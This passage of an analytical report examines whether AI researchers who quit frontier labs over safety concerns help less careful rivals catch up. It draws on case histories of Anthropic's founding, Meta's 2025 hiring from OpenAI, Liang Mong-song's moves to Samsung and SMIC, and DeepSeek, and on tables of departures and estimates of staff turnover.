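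At an AI company, the equivalent of co-authors is the handful of people who work closely with the person who leaves. In the earlier example of a developer with a thousand researchers, a resignation cost the company about 0.12 days of progress over a year. If ten close collaborators also became 5% to 8% less productive for that year, the company would lose a further 0.18 to 0.29 days. The effect on colleagues would then be larger than the loss of the person's own work. (Output is all these studies measure, so they do not bear on whether the replacement would care less about risk.)

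Those figures are probably too high for an ordinary resignation. The American scientists who died were stars, and their co-authors could no longer consult them. Someone who resigns can often hand over unfinished work, and a company can assign another employee to it, whereas a university can seldom reassign a professor's joint research. The figures might be about right, or even too low, for someone like Coxon, if few of his colleagues knew as much as he did about how another leading company trains its models.

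## Case histories of people and teams who moved to rivals

Averages over thousands of job changes are little help in understanding the rare move that changes an industry. By following one person or team closely, a researcher can establish what they knew, whether they left over safety, what their new employer went on to achieve and what else might explain that achievement. In the cases below, only Anthropic's founders left over safety. Meta, Samsung and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC recruited from rivals for ordinary commercial reasons, and DeepSeek came close to the leading developers with staff mostly trained in China.

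### Anthropic's founders

Anthropic is the strongest example of a departure over safety creating a frontier competitor. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research, left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and they founded the company in 2021. They left because they thought OpenAI gave too little weight to safety, according to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese report based on a Business Insider article.

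The journalist Karen Hao gave a more complicated account in her book *Empire of AI* (2025). Some of the group had complained to board members about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They accused him of letting colleagues think they had a say in the Microsoft partnership and the release of GPT-3 when he had already decided. Hao accepts that the group disagreed with OpenAI about safety, but she thinks Amodei also wanted more control over how AI developed. Mixed motives like these are probably common, and the founders themselves say they left because of safety.

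Few people knew more about building large language models than Anthropic's founders. Amodei had co-led the team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, and Tom Brown was first author on the GPT-3 paper. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. Jared Kaplan had led the work on "scaling laws", formulas that predict how much a model improves as its data, computing power and size increase. Hao reported that Amodei wanted to use ten thousand chips at once, at a time when researchers considered a few dozen a large training run.

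Much of this was public before the founders left. OpenAI's researchers published the scaling laws in January 2020 and the GPT-3 paper later that year, so any rival with enough money could have read both and started. By Hao's account, the large companies held back anyway. Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, urged his division to pool its computing power for one giant model, but Google's leaders did not take up the idea until ChatGPT alarmed them. DeepMind had an even better source in Geoffrey Irving, who had led research in OpenAI's safety group. He joined DeepMind in October 2019 and circulated a memo he had brought with him on the benefits of scaling up language models. DeepMind shifted more resources to the idea after GPT-3 came out, so it seems to have waited for public proof before acting on one of OpenAI's most valuable ideas.

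A recruit at an established company needs someone's support to use what they know. Founders have to persuade investors, but nobody inside the company can overrule them, which is one reason a new company may use know-how sooner.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. It said the following year that it had not wanted to speed up progress in AI capabilities. But in November 2023, Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic that OpenAI's leaders had rushed out ChatGPT a year earlier partly because of rumors that Anthropic was building a chatbot. If so, Anthropic sped up its founders' former employer with a product it had not released. The rush probably brought ChatGPT forward by months rather than years, since OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 and planned to release it early in 2023. But ChatGPT also prompted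 Google, Meta and several Chinese companies to spend heavily on large models, so its earlier release significantly affected other developers too.

Anthropic's restraint did not last. It released Claude in March 2023, and a month later a leaked investor pitch described plans to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. Amazon eventually invested $8 billion. In October 2024 Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer by itself, ahead of its main rivals. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) described the company in May 2026 as a $380 billion frontier laboratory, and six months later its Claude Fable 5.2 set the record on Epoch AI's capability index. Reaching the front took about five years and a great deal of outside investment, so the founders' know-how only partly explains how Anthropic got there.

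### Did Anthropic speed up the race?

In a 2025 forum post, a critic of the company argued that its founders had been accelerating AI all along, first by scaling up GPT in the name of safety and then by starting a company that advertised its focus on safety while competing on capabilities. The critic thought each step shortened the time to powerful AI so much that nothing else the founders did could make up for it.

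The complaint about GPT concerns what they did as OpenAI's employees, so it can't count against their resignation. It may even count in favor of it, because people that good at scaling would presumably have kept doing it for OpenAI. The complaint about the new company is harder to dismiss, though the critic conceded that OpenAI had been more reckless with its releases and that the Anthropic releases in question were not major advances on the state of the art. The second concession no longer holds, given Anthropic's record as of November 2026.

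Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic employee, also made the charge in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026). Zarkesh joined the company in October 2024, came to lead an internal research-infrastructure team and resigned around the end of August 2026, partly because Zarkesh had lost confidence that Anthropic's existence made the world better off. Zarkesh accuses Anthropic of having "significantly accelerated the AI race" by advancing the frontier and by adding to the pressure on OpenAI and Google to focus on AI that can improve itself. The letter also accuses Anthropic of speeding up China's AI development through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers.

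None of these routes requires anyone to change employers. If Zarkesh is right, what the founders knew in 2021 has since helped less careful developers through Anthropic's products and the competition it created.

Zarkesh also said that the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, later aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and over time came to regard progress toward self-improving AI as desirable. Someone who believes their company is more likely than its rivals to do good has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes each compromise on safety easier to justify. Zarkesh also warned that a company that justifies racing by its distrust of competitors has an incentive to keep distrusting them, which makes an agreement to slow down harder to reach. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, the firms' expectations of each other can determine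 whether they pace themselves or race.

Zarkesh did not quantify the acceleration, and the claim is one insider's judgment. The letter also gives Anthropic considerable credit for its alignment research, its work on regulation and its decision to delay training its next frontier model. Zarkesh found it deeply unsettling to think that work that had been a source of pride might have made the world worse.

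Amodei has long defended building at the frontier as a "race to the top", arguing, in IT之家's summary, that leading developers' safety advances eventually spread to other companies. The best evidence for this is the spread of safety frameworks. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, and at least twelve developers now have one. But sixteen companies also promised governments at a May 2024 summit in Seoul that they would write such documents, so Anthropic's example was not the only pressure on them. Weaker standards can spread too, and Anthropic is one of the four leading developers that have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause.

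Zarkesh thinks the strategy failed for a more personal reason, which is that Anthropic alienated the people it hoped would follow its example.

The founders moved to the company with the better grades for care, so by the index's measure their resignation does not meet the care condition. The grades don't address Zarkesh's worry, because they measure a company's own conduct and don't mark it down for making its competitors hurry. Zarkesh could accept every grade and still think that founding Anthropic was a mistake. Someone who defends the founding could accept that Anthropic sped up the race and still prefer a fast race with Anthropic near the front to a slower one without it.

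The evidence that Anthropic's founding sped up AI development is stronger than the evidence that it raised standards. Reporters have described OpenAI hurrying one product because of Anthropic, but it is hard to name a precaution that a rival took only because Anthropic had taken it first. OpenAI lost several of its best researchers and still released ChatGPT about two years later. It is still very uncertain what would have happened if Amodei's group had stayed. OpenAI might have moved faster, or the group might have persuaded it to release later. Armstrong's race model, in which an extra competitor adds danger, assumes that losing the founders did not weaken OpenAI.

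### Meta's recruits from OpenAI

In mid-2025 Meta was the kind of developer that the know-how argument is about. It was behind, it had plenty of money, and it scored well below OpenAI in published safety ratings. It then offered researchers at other companies enormous sums to join a new laboratory. Keenable's *Meta raided OpenAI in mid-2025, then Anthropic drained Google DeepMind* (2026), an automated compilation of public reports, lists twelve moves from OpenAI to Meta, ten of them in June and July 2025. The recruits went for pay, computing power and the chance to build something new, not because of safety, so their moves provide no evidence about what people who leave on principle do next. But they are a good test of what happens when a less careful developer gains a lot of know-how at once.

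The recruits knew things that Meta needed. Trapit Bansal had worked on using reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train OpenAI's models to reason step by step before answering. Meta's Llama 4 models had no reasoning version when they were released on April 5, 2025. Shengjia Zhao, who became the new laboratory's chief scientist, had helped create ChatGPT and GPT-4.

One way to measure Meta's progress is by how far each release lagged behind a rival's first comparable model. Meta reported at launch that Llama 4 Maverick did better than GPT-4o on many benchmarks. OpenAI had released GPT-4o 327 days earlier, so Meta's lag was at most about eleven months by that comparison. A year later, the lag for Muse Spark, the new laboratory's first model, was 62 days on Epoch AI's index. The first figure is much rougher because it depends on benchmarks that Meta chose, and the true lag could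 have been a few months shorter. Even so, Meta went from well behind its rivals to close behind them within nine months of its main round of hiring.

Meta was also buying many chips, and its capital spending, much of it on data centers for AI, rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to about $72 billion in 2025. It paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and put Scale's chief executive in charge of the new laboratory. With these changes, Meta would probably have improved even if it had hired no one from OpenAI.

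Meta's account of Muse Spark helps separate the effect of better methods from that of more chips. The company said it had rebuilt the way it trained models and could now match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. More spending alone could not have produced that gain in know-how. The gain also seems faster than normal progress, since researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds each year. But Llama 4 was widely seen as a disappointment, and a poor starting point makes any improvement look larger.

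Some of the new know-how may not have come from recruits. DeepSeek published a method for training reasoning models in January 2025, before Llama 4 came out, and Meta's existing staff could read it. Researchers also carry knowledge between companies when they change jobs. Keenable's list shows that Barret Zoph went from OpenAI to the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, back to OpenAI and then to Google DeepMind within about two years.

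For a rough upper estimate, suppose that half of the 265-day improvement came from what the recruits knew, and that the twelve people on the list who moved from OpenAI contributed equally to all of that half. Each would then have saved Meta about 11 days. The high case in the speed-up formula gives 9 days for a person who is certain to move (180 × 0.1 × 0.5), so it no longer looks too high. The 11 days is probably too high as an average, because Meta also recruited from other companies and the list is likely incomplete. These recruits were also people whom Meta chose for what they knew, gave important jobs and surrounded with former colleagues. A researcher who left OpenAI in protest and joined Meta alone would seldom have all of those advantages.

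### Liang Mong-song at Samsung and SMIC

People often tell one case from the semiconductor industry as the story of a single man, Liang Mong-song. He spent 17 years at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Apple and many others, and helped lead the development of FinFET, an energy-saving design that chipmakers adopted in the mid-2010s. *The Liang Mong-song Story* (Chen, 2015), a magazine article that treats Liang as a traitor, reports that TSMC named him as the inventor on related patents and paid him more than NT$36 million a year on average.

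Liang's grievance was about his career. When TSMC's head of research retired in 2006, the company split the job in two and gave both posts to other people. It moved Liang to a program to extend the use of older technologies, and he testified that this left him feeling "cheated, insulted and completely unappreciated". He resigned in 2009, telling TSMC that he wanted to spend time with his parents and teach at a Taiwanese university.

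| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2009 | Liang leaves TSMC, having agreed not to join a competitor for two years |
| August 2009 | He becomes a visiting professor at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, which Samsung backs |
| February 2011 | His non-compete agreement expires |
| July 2011 | He joins Samsung as chief technology officer of its System LSI division |
| May 2014 | A Taiwanese appeal court bars him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015 |
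| December 2014 | Samsung begins mass production of 14-nanometer FinFET chips |
| August 2015 | Taiwan's Supreme Court dismisses his appeal |

TSMC had tried to use money as well as a contract to keep him from joining a competitor. It withheld half of his bonus shares, which he would lose if he joined one within two years. After he assured the company that he would not join Samsung, it paid him more than NT$100 million for the shares in three installments. He started at Samsung two months after the last payment.

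TSMC argued that he had been helping Samsung well before then. According to court records, he spent 340 of 630 days in South Korea while teaching one course for three hours a week. A Korean law firm hired by TSMC found that he taught at Samsung's in-house university, inside a factory complex, and that his ten students were experienced Samsung employees. A two-year ban on working for a competitor does little good if the employee can teach the competitor's engineers during that time.

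The courts did not find that Liang had leaked anything. TSMC had asked them to forbid him to disclose its secrets, to give Samsung information about its research staff or to work for Samsung until the end of 2015. The trial court granted the first two requests but refused the third because the non-compete had expired (TIPLO, *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung*, 2015). The appeal court granted all three. Lu Wei-han, a Taiwanese judge who reviewed the rulings in *不可避免揭露原則於我國實務之發展* (2026), quotes the appeal court's reasoning that Liang might already have infringed TSMC's secrets, or was at least highly likely to. The court based this conclusion on Liang himself, the two companies and his conduct after leaving, and warned against treating every such case the same way.

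The appeal court also held that TSMC's core secrets would not quickly lose their secrecy just because technology advances fast. The knowledge it was protecting was already five years old. Knowledge of how to train AI models goes out of date much faster, so someone in Liang's position at an AI company would be useful to a rival for a much shorter time.

TSMC commissioned experts to compare several generations of chips under electron microscopes. The industry labels generations in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer ones. Samsung's 65-nanometer chips resembled those of IBM, where its technology originally came from. Its 45-, 32- and 28-nanometer chips looked more and more like TSMC's, and the experts listed seven key areas of the process that were nearly identical. The most striking similarity was in one part of the 28-nanometer transistor, which was diamond-shaped in both Samsung's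 and TSMC's chips but U-shaped in IBM's.

These similarities are weaker evidence about Liang than they seem. Apple's first iPad, which went on sale in April 2010, already contained a 45-nanometer Samsung chip. Chipmakers spend years developing each generation, so Samsung must have settled most of that process before Liang reached South Korea in August 2009. If its chips had begun to resemble TSMC's without him, the cause was something else, such as other recruits, shared equipment suppliers or Samsung's own study of TSMC's products. The 28-nanometer similarities fit the timing of his move better, but TSMC paid for the report.

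Samsung's commercial advantage was that it began mass production of FinFET chips at least six months before TSMC expected to. In the speed-up formula, k is above 1 because Samsung closed the whole gap and moved ahead. Liang was not solely responsible, since five former TSMC colleagues went to Samsung with him. Samsung also largely skipped the 20-nanometer generation, on which TSMC had spent effort to win Apple's business, and Electronics360's *Samsung Begins Mass Production of 14nm Mobile Processor* (2015) attributes Samsung's lead to this. ExtremeTech (2015) rejected the story of a single turncoat, arguing that modern chipmaking takes enormous capital, hundreds of engineers and years of steady improvement.

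Liang could have influenced the decision to skip a generation, though. Someone who knew how far TSMC had got with FinFET could have told Samsung that the risk was worth taking, and examining Samsung's transistors would not reveal such advice. An industry executive who read the ruling for Chen thought Samsung had caught up so quickly that only know-how from TSMC could explain it.

The lead was brief. Apple bought the processors for its 2015 phones from both companies, and TSMC made all of those for the next year's model.

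Liang's second move allows a comparison over a longer period. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, hired him as co-chief executive in October 2017, according to Yicai Global's *SMIC’s Shares Dive After Co-CEO Is Said to Have Quit*. Three years later, he threatened to resign in a dispute over the appointment of his former boss. Wccftech's *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted* reproduces a letter attributed to him, which says he and more than 2,000 engineers completed five generations of development, from 28 to 7 nanometers, in about three years. The letter says an average company would need more than ten years, but the production dates make the achievement look less impressive.

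| Generation | Production at the leaders | Production at SMIC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nanometers | TSMC, 2011 | 2015 | About 4 years |
| 14 nanometers | Samsung, December 2014 | Late 2019 | About 5 years |
| 7 nanometers | TSMC, 2018 | 2021 or 2022 | 3 to 4 years |

Four years after Liang joined SMIC, the company was about as far behind on its newest generation of chips as it had been before he came. Keeping pace was still an achievement, because the United States was cutting SMIC off from the most advanced equipment, and the company might have stalled without him. But he helped SMIC far less than he had helped Samsung, which was already close to the front when he arrived and had better machines, more money and a stronger research staff. This fits the expectation that a recruit's methods do little for an AI developer that is short of chips.

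SMIC could also learn from many other people from Taiwan. Verdict reports that its founder hired a team of TSMC engineers in 2000. Fortune (2021) found mainland chipmakers' dependence on Taiwanese engineers more remarkable than the boardroom quarrel about Liang, who withdrew his resignation and stayed as co-chief executive.

### DeepSeek's home-trained staff

DeepSeek is a less careful developer by any published rating, with an F in the AI Safety Index. It got close to the frontier without hiring many people from the companies ahead of it. A Chinese hedge fund manager founded it in 2023, and on January 20, 2025, it released R1, a reasoning model it reported to be about as good as OpenAI's o1. OpenAI had previewed o1 only 130 days earlier and had hidden the model's raw reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

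In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University's Hoover Institution traced the education and careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's main technical papers. More than half had never left China to study or work. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, and most of those had returned to China.

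That quarter may have brought useful knowledge home, as Zegart and Johnston feared. But American universities teach general machine learning skills, and a former student does not know how OpenAI trained o1. The study covers only people named on papers, so it would miss any adviser DeepSeek chose not to name. Even so, its findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that a trailing developer needs the leader's former employees.

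DeepSeek also had about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips, which its parent fund had bought before the United States restricted their sale to China. It could read Western laboratories' published research and study the models that Meta and others had released for anyone to download. Soon after R1 came out, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has sped up China through distillation of its own models. Distillation cannot explain all of DeepSeek's progress, because DeepSeek described its reinforcement-learning method in a paper and other researchers soon got similar methods to work on smaller models. To the extent that distillation did help, it was a cheaper and faster way to learn from a rival than hiring one of its researchers.

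The case bears most directly on r, the share of a recruit's contribution that a developer would have made anyway. DeepSeek had a model comparable to o1 130 days after the o1 preview. If a researcher had quit OpenAI on the day of the preview and explained the whole method to DeepSeek the next morning, this could have saved DeepSeek at most those 130 days, and in practice much less, because it would still have had to train the model. A recruit who arrived before the preview could have saved more. Often the most valuable information is that a method works at all, and companies announce that themselves when they release a product.

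DeepSeek lost its position, and by June 2026 it had no model in the top ten. A shortage of chips may explain the decline better than a shortage of know-how. But staff trained in China may also find it easier to copy a breakthrough than to keep up with a long series of unpublished improvements.

### Why well-known cases cannot give a rate

People remember these cases because something dramatic happened. A magazine investigated Liang in January 2015 because TSMC had just admitted to falling behind Samsung. If Samsung's FinFET process had failed, nobody would have counted the days he spent in South Korea. The same selection bias applies to companies. Like Anthropic, Thinking Machines Lab started with prominent researchers from OpenAI and a great deal of money, although not for safety reasons. According to Keenable, it lost seven people from late 2025 on, four of whom returned to OpenAI. A history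 of spin-outs that included only Anthropic would make founding a frontier developer look much easier than it is.

One case is enough to establish that something is possible. A group that leaves over safety can build a company at the frontier within five years. A less careful developer can close most of a gap of up to eleven months within a year of hiring a dozen or more of a rival's researchers, at least if it also spends tens of billions of dollars. These large outcomes set the upper end of what a resignation might do.

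Case histories don't help estimate p, the chance that a person who resigns over safety joins a less careful developer. If a hundred researchers resigned over safety and one of them transformed a less careful developer, someone would write a book about that person. The other ninety-nine might have gone to non-profits, universities or more careful companies with little public notice. To estimate p, researchers have to start with a list of the people who resigned over safety and find out where each of them went.

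## Where people who left over safety went

The table below covers January 2024 to early December 2026. It lists people who left a frontier AI developer and said publicly that the handling of AI risk, by that company or by the industry, was a main reason. It relies on their own statements because AI developers do not publish the reasons people leave. "Rated higher" refers to the grades in the *AI Safety Index*. "Outside the field" means work outside AI companies, research organizations and government, including writing and speaking about AI.

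| Name | Left | Employer | Work | Next post | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | February 2024 | OpenAI | Safety | Not known | Unknown |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2024 | OpenAI | Safety (governance) | Founded the AI Futures Project | Evaluator or non-profit |
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | OpenAI | Safety | Anthropic | Frontier developer, rated higher |
| Joe Benton | August 2026 | Anthropic | Safety | METR | Evaluator or non-profit |
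| Shaya Zarkesh | August 2026 | Anthropic | Research infrastructure | Not known | Unknown |
| Jacob Coxon | September 2026 | Anthropic | Capabilities | Public speaking on AI (his stated plan) | Outside the field |
| David Robinson | By October 2026 | OpenAI | Safety | Not known | Unknown |

Leike is the only one of the seven known to have joined another frontier developer. He had co-led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which was supposed to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) quotes his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic the same month he left. The first edition of the *AI Safety Index*, published that December, ranked Anthropic above OpenAI, as every later edition has. His move is the best single example supporting the counter-claim that people who quit over safety choose careful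 employers.

Kokotajlo told Goldman that colleagues who focused mainly on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can, were "being increasingly marginalized". His non-profit, the AI Futures Project, publishes forecasts of AI development. Benton's new employer, METR, is also independent but works closely with AI companies. Benton wrote that he was pessimistic about restraint "while the frontier is invisible to everyone outside the companies". What he learned at Anthropic should help METR judge what other developers tell it. Know-how that former employees bring to an evaluator can therefore still affect a less careful developer, though mostly by making that developer's claims easier to check.

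Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He argued in The Atlantic that the company's method of releasing products and then fixing the problems "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Simon's NPR interview, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), also describes him as having quit over safety. He has not announced a next job.

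Coxon's entry is based on what he said he would do. Within a month of resigning, he was due to testify at a New York City Council hearing on a package of AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Testifying fits that plan, but he could still take a job anywhere.

### Departures that do not meet the rule

The table omits several well-known people who did not clearly say that they left over safety. Ilya Sutskever, who led the superalignment team with Leike, resigned the same week. In his farewell message, he said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. A month later he founded Safe Superintelligence. The company's name suggests that he cared about safety, but including him on that basis would mean guessing at his motives, which the table's rule is meant to prevent.

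John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 to focus on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. He said that a lack of support for this research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving.

Four other cases are close enough that a reasonable person might include them:

- Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, left in October 2024. He mainly wanted to publish freely and work independently of the industry, though he also wrote that no frontier developer was ready for AGI. He later founded a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies.
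- Steven Adler, a safety researcher, left OpenAI in November 2024 and announced it in January 2025 along with a warning about the pace of AI development, which Fortune (2025) covered. He stopped short of calling it his reason for leaving, and has since written independently about AI safety.
- Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left in February 2026 with a letter that said "the world is in peril". CNN (2026) noted that he did not say why he was leaving. ABC15 read the letter as also suggesting tension between the company's values and its decisions. He said he hoped to study poetry.
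- Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the same week over the company's advertising plans and the potential for ChatGPT to manipulate users, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). That is certainly a complaint about harm, but not obviously one about the risks that safety ratings cover.

### How much seven people can establish

| Category | Meet the rule | With the four close cases |
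|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer, rated higher | 1 | 1 |
| Frontier developer, rated lower | 0 | 0 |
| New company | 0 | 0 |
| Independent evaluator or non-profit | 2 | 3 |
| Government or policy | 0 | 0 |
| Outside the field | 1 | 3 |
| Unknown | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 7 | 11 |

None of the people who resigned over safety is known to have joined a lower-rated developer, as the counter-claim predicts, but only four destinations are known. If each person who resigns over safety joins a lower-rated developer with probability p, the chance that none of four does so is (1 − p)⁴. In the high case of the speed-up formula, where p = 0.3, that chance is 24%. It falls below 5% only when p exceeds 0.53. Including the close cases raises the number of known destinations to seven and lowers that threshold to 0.35.

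These figures are calculated as if the leavers were a random sample, which they are not, and they exclude the three people whose destinations are unknown. If all three had joined lower-rated developers, the share would be three out of seven, or 43%. That seems unlikely, because reporters would probably have covered a move to xAI by someone who had publicly condemned OpenAI or Anthropic, and two of the three had left only a few months earlier.

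Where people can go also depends on where they start. Someone who leaves OpenAI can move to Anthropic, as Leike did, but no frontier developer is rated higher than Anthropic. For Benton, Zarkesh and Coxon, any job at another frontier developer would have been a step down in the ratings. Fortune (2026) observed that most earlier public resignations had been from OpenAI, and few from Anthropic. If more of the people who resign in future come from Anthropic, fewer will be able to move to a more careful rival, and more will have to either leave frontier work or abandon the principle by joining a lower-rated developer.

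### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides of the dispute.

| Name | What is public about the case | Next post |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Said OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident | Not known |
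| Mikita Balesni | Worked with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI; believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety first | Not known |
| Jasmine Wang | Signed the group's letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies | Not known |

OpenAI says that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this. Either way, the researchers did not choose to leave, so their departures are not evidence of whether people who quit on principle choose careful employers. Their next jobs will be more informative, since a less careful developer could try to recruit them like anyone else.

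Balesni's work also shows that some of what safety researchers know is meant for rivals to use. According to the group's letter, he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. If a competitor hired him and learned more about monitoring its own models, most people who worry about know-how reaching competitors would probably be pleased.

### Safety staff who moved the other way

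Some safety staff who did not resign in protest have moved to a lower-rated developer. In February 2026, Sam Altman announced that Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, would become OpenAI's head of preparedness, responsible for anticipating severe risks from its models. Both the *AI Safety Index* and AI Lab Watch rate OpenAI below Anthropic. The obvious attraction was the job itself, since few posts in the industry carry as much responsibility for a company's precautions. Pay may have mattered too, as OpenAI had advertised the job at $555,000 a year plus equity.

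Lilian Weng's career fits the counter-claim less well. She led safety work at OpenAI, left in late 2024 and co-founded Thinking Machines Lab. In July 2026 she left that company, and Axios relayed a report that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Her return doesn't count here as a move to a less careful developer, because Thinking Machines has no grade in the index and she had not left OpenAI in protest. But it means that a background in safety doesn't guarantee that someone will avoid capabilities research, and self-improvement is the kind that worries Coxon and Benton most.

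The better-documented moves are to Anthropic. Fortune (2024) called the company the main beneficiary of researchers' worries about reckless employers, and Brandom (2026), in *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster*, described it as still drawing alignment researchers away from OpenAI. Andrea Vallone, one of OpenAI's senior safety research leads, had just made that move. Moves in the other direction are probably undercounted, because reporters like this story and would give less attention to a safety researcher who quietly took a job at Meta or xAI.

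A safety researcher who joins a less careful developer might speed it up or make it more careful. Scandinaro's move probably did little to help OpenAI catch up, because OpenAI was already at or near the front. For a developer further behind, the high-case estimate is that a recruit who is certain to arrive would save 9 days. A safety researcher who does not continue their old work would save about 2.9 days, if the 32% from Singh and Agrawal's breakdown applies.

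Under the crude conversion of days into risk used with Armstrong's race model, 2.9 days raises the probability of disaster from 25% to about 26.2%. The recruit would need to lower it by at least 1.2 percentage points to do more good than harm. The model leaves out the benefit of precautions at a company that loses the race, so that benefit has to be estimated separately. A monitoring system that caught a misbehaving AI model before release might lower the risk by far more than 1.2 points, but a careful report that executives ignored wouldn't lower it at all.

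A recruit's effect on a developer's speed therefore depends largely on whether the recruit has the authority to delay a launch. Safety staff without that authority may mostly make launches run more smoothly, because a company that wants to release quickly needs people who can finish its safety paperwork on time. Robinson complained that OpenAI sprints from one launch to the next without leaving enough room for care, and he also wrote the reports that accompanied those launches.

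The two kinds of work are also not always separate. Geoffrey Irving, who took the memo on scaling to DeepMind, came from OpenAI's safety group. A quicker employer might have acted on the memo at once.

### How researchers move in general

The speed-up formula compares p with p₀, the probability that the same person would have joined a less careful developer anyway. The best public evidence on ordinary job moves comes from Zeki Data, a British company that analyzes data on technical workers. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes its study of 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. Of those who had left Google DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta, 14% to OpenAI and 40% elsewhere.

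39% of DeepMind's leavers joined a rival that the *AI Safety Index* rates higher, and at least 21% joined one it rates lower. AI Lab Watch ranks DeepMind above OpenAI, so on that scorecard the figures are 25% and at least 35%. The share who joined lower-rated rivals could be larger on either scorecard, since some of the remaining 40% may have gone to developers such as Mistral.

Current and former staff blamed the departures on large cash offers, low morale, frustration with Google's place in the AI race and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. None of the reasons Nolan lists is about safety. DeepMind researchers who leave out of ordinary ambition now go to Anthropic more than anywhere else, so joining Anthropic is weaker evidence that someone acted on conscience than it was when Leike did it. A source told Axios that Dario Amodei has expressed concern about recruits who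 come for the money rather than the mission.

The 21% is a share of people who had already left, though, and most employees don't leave in a given year. Zeki's figures allow a rough estimate of how many do. OpenAI's research and engineering staff grew by about 97% a year, and in 2025 it hired 5.7 people for every one who left. If it starts a year with 100 people and ends with 197, its average staff is about 148. Each exit corresponds to a net gain of 4.7 people, so a gain of 97 implies about 21 exits, or 14% of the average staff. The same calculation for Anthropic, with growth of 152% and 22 hires per exit, gives about 4%. Neither result is precise, because the growth rates are averages since 2022 and the hiring ratios are for 2025 alone.

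If a quarter of the people who leave OpenAI join a lower-rated developer, an OpenAI researcher who stays has about a 3.5% chance of making such a move in a given year and about a 10% chance over three years. The one-quarter share is an assumption based loosely on DeepMind's leavers. For Anthropic, nearly every move to a rival is a move to a lower-rated developer. If 60% of its leavers make such a move, the same proportion as DeepMind's leavers who went to the three named rivals, the annual chance is about 2.5%. The earlier example, in which resigning slowed a less careful developer down, used 0.15 for p₀, which is too high for an OpenAI researcher unless the comparison runs for more than four years.

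This makes the counter-claim harder to establish. Resigning reduces the flow of people to less careful developers only if p is below roughly 0.1 over three years, or below 0.035 over one. Being 95% confident that p is below 0.1 would take 29 known destinations with no moves to a lower-rated developer, and 0.035 would take 85, but the record has only four known destinations. However, later movers bring fresher knowledge, so a resignation could still slow less careful developers down even if p were slightly above p₀.

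Zeki's method relies on public information and may undercount people. It excludes managers and executives, but several of the people who resigned over safety ran teams. It also doesn't record why each person left, so a few safety-motivated resignations may be mixed in with the ordinary moves.

Counts based on press reports include the names of the people involved but are less stable. Keenable's automated tool produced three such counts for nearly the same period.

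| Count | Moves found | Most common destination |
|---|---|---|
| Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026) | 41 | Meta, with 24 |
| Keenable's *Frontier AI talent movement* (2026) | 25 | OpenAI, with 10 |
| Keenable's *Half of all frontier-lab moves ended at Meta* (2026) | 51 | Meta, with about half |

The counts differ partly because they use different definitions. The count of 41 covers direct moves between seven named laboratories and excludes people who founded companies, while the count of 25 also includes moves to newly formed research laboratories. But the counts also conflict on destinations, with six moves to OpenAI in the count of 41 and ten in the count of 25. All three counts depend on what reporters chose to cover, which favors famous people and bidding wars.

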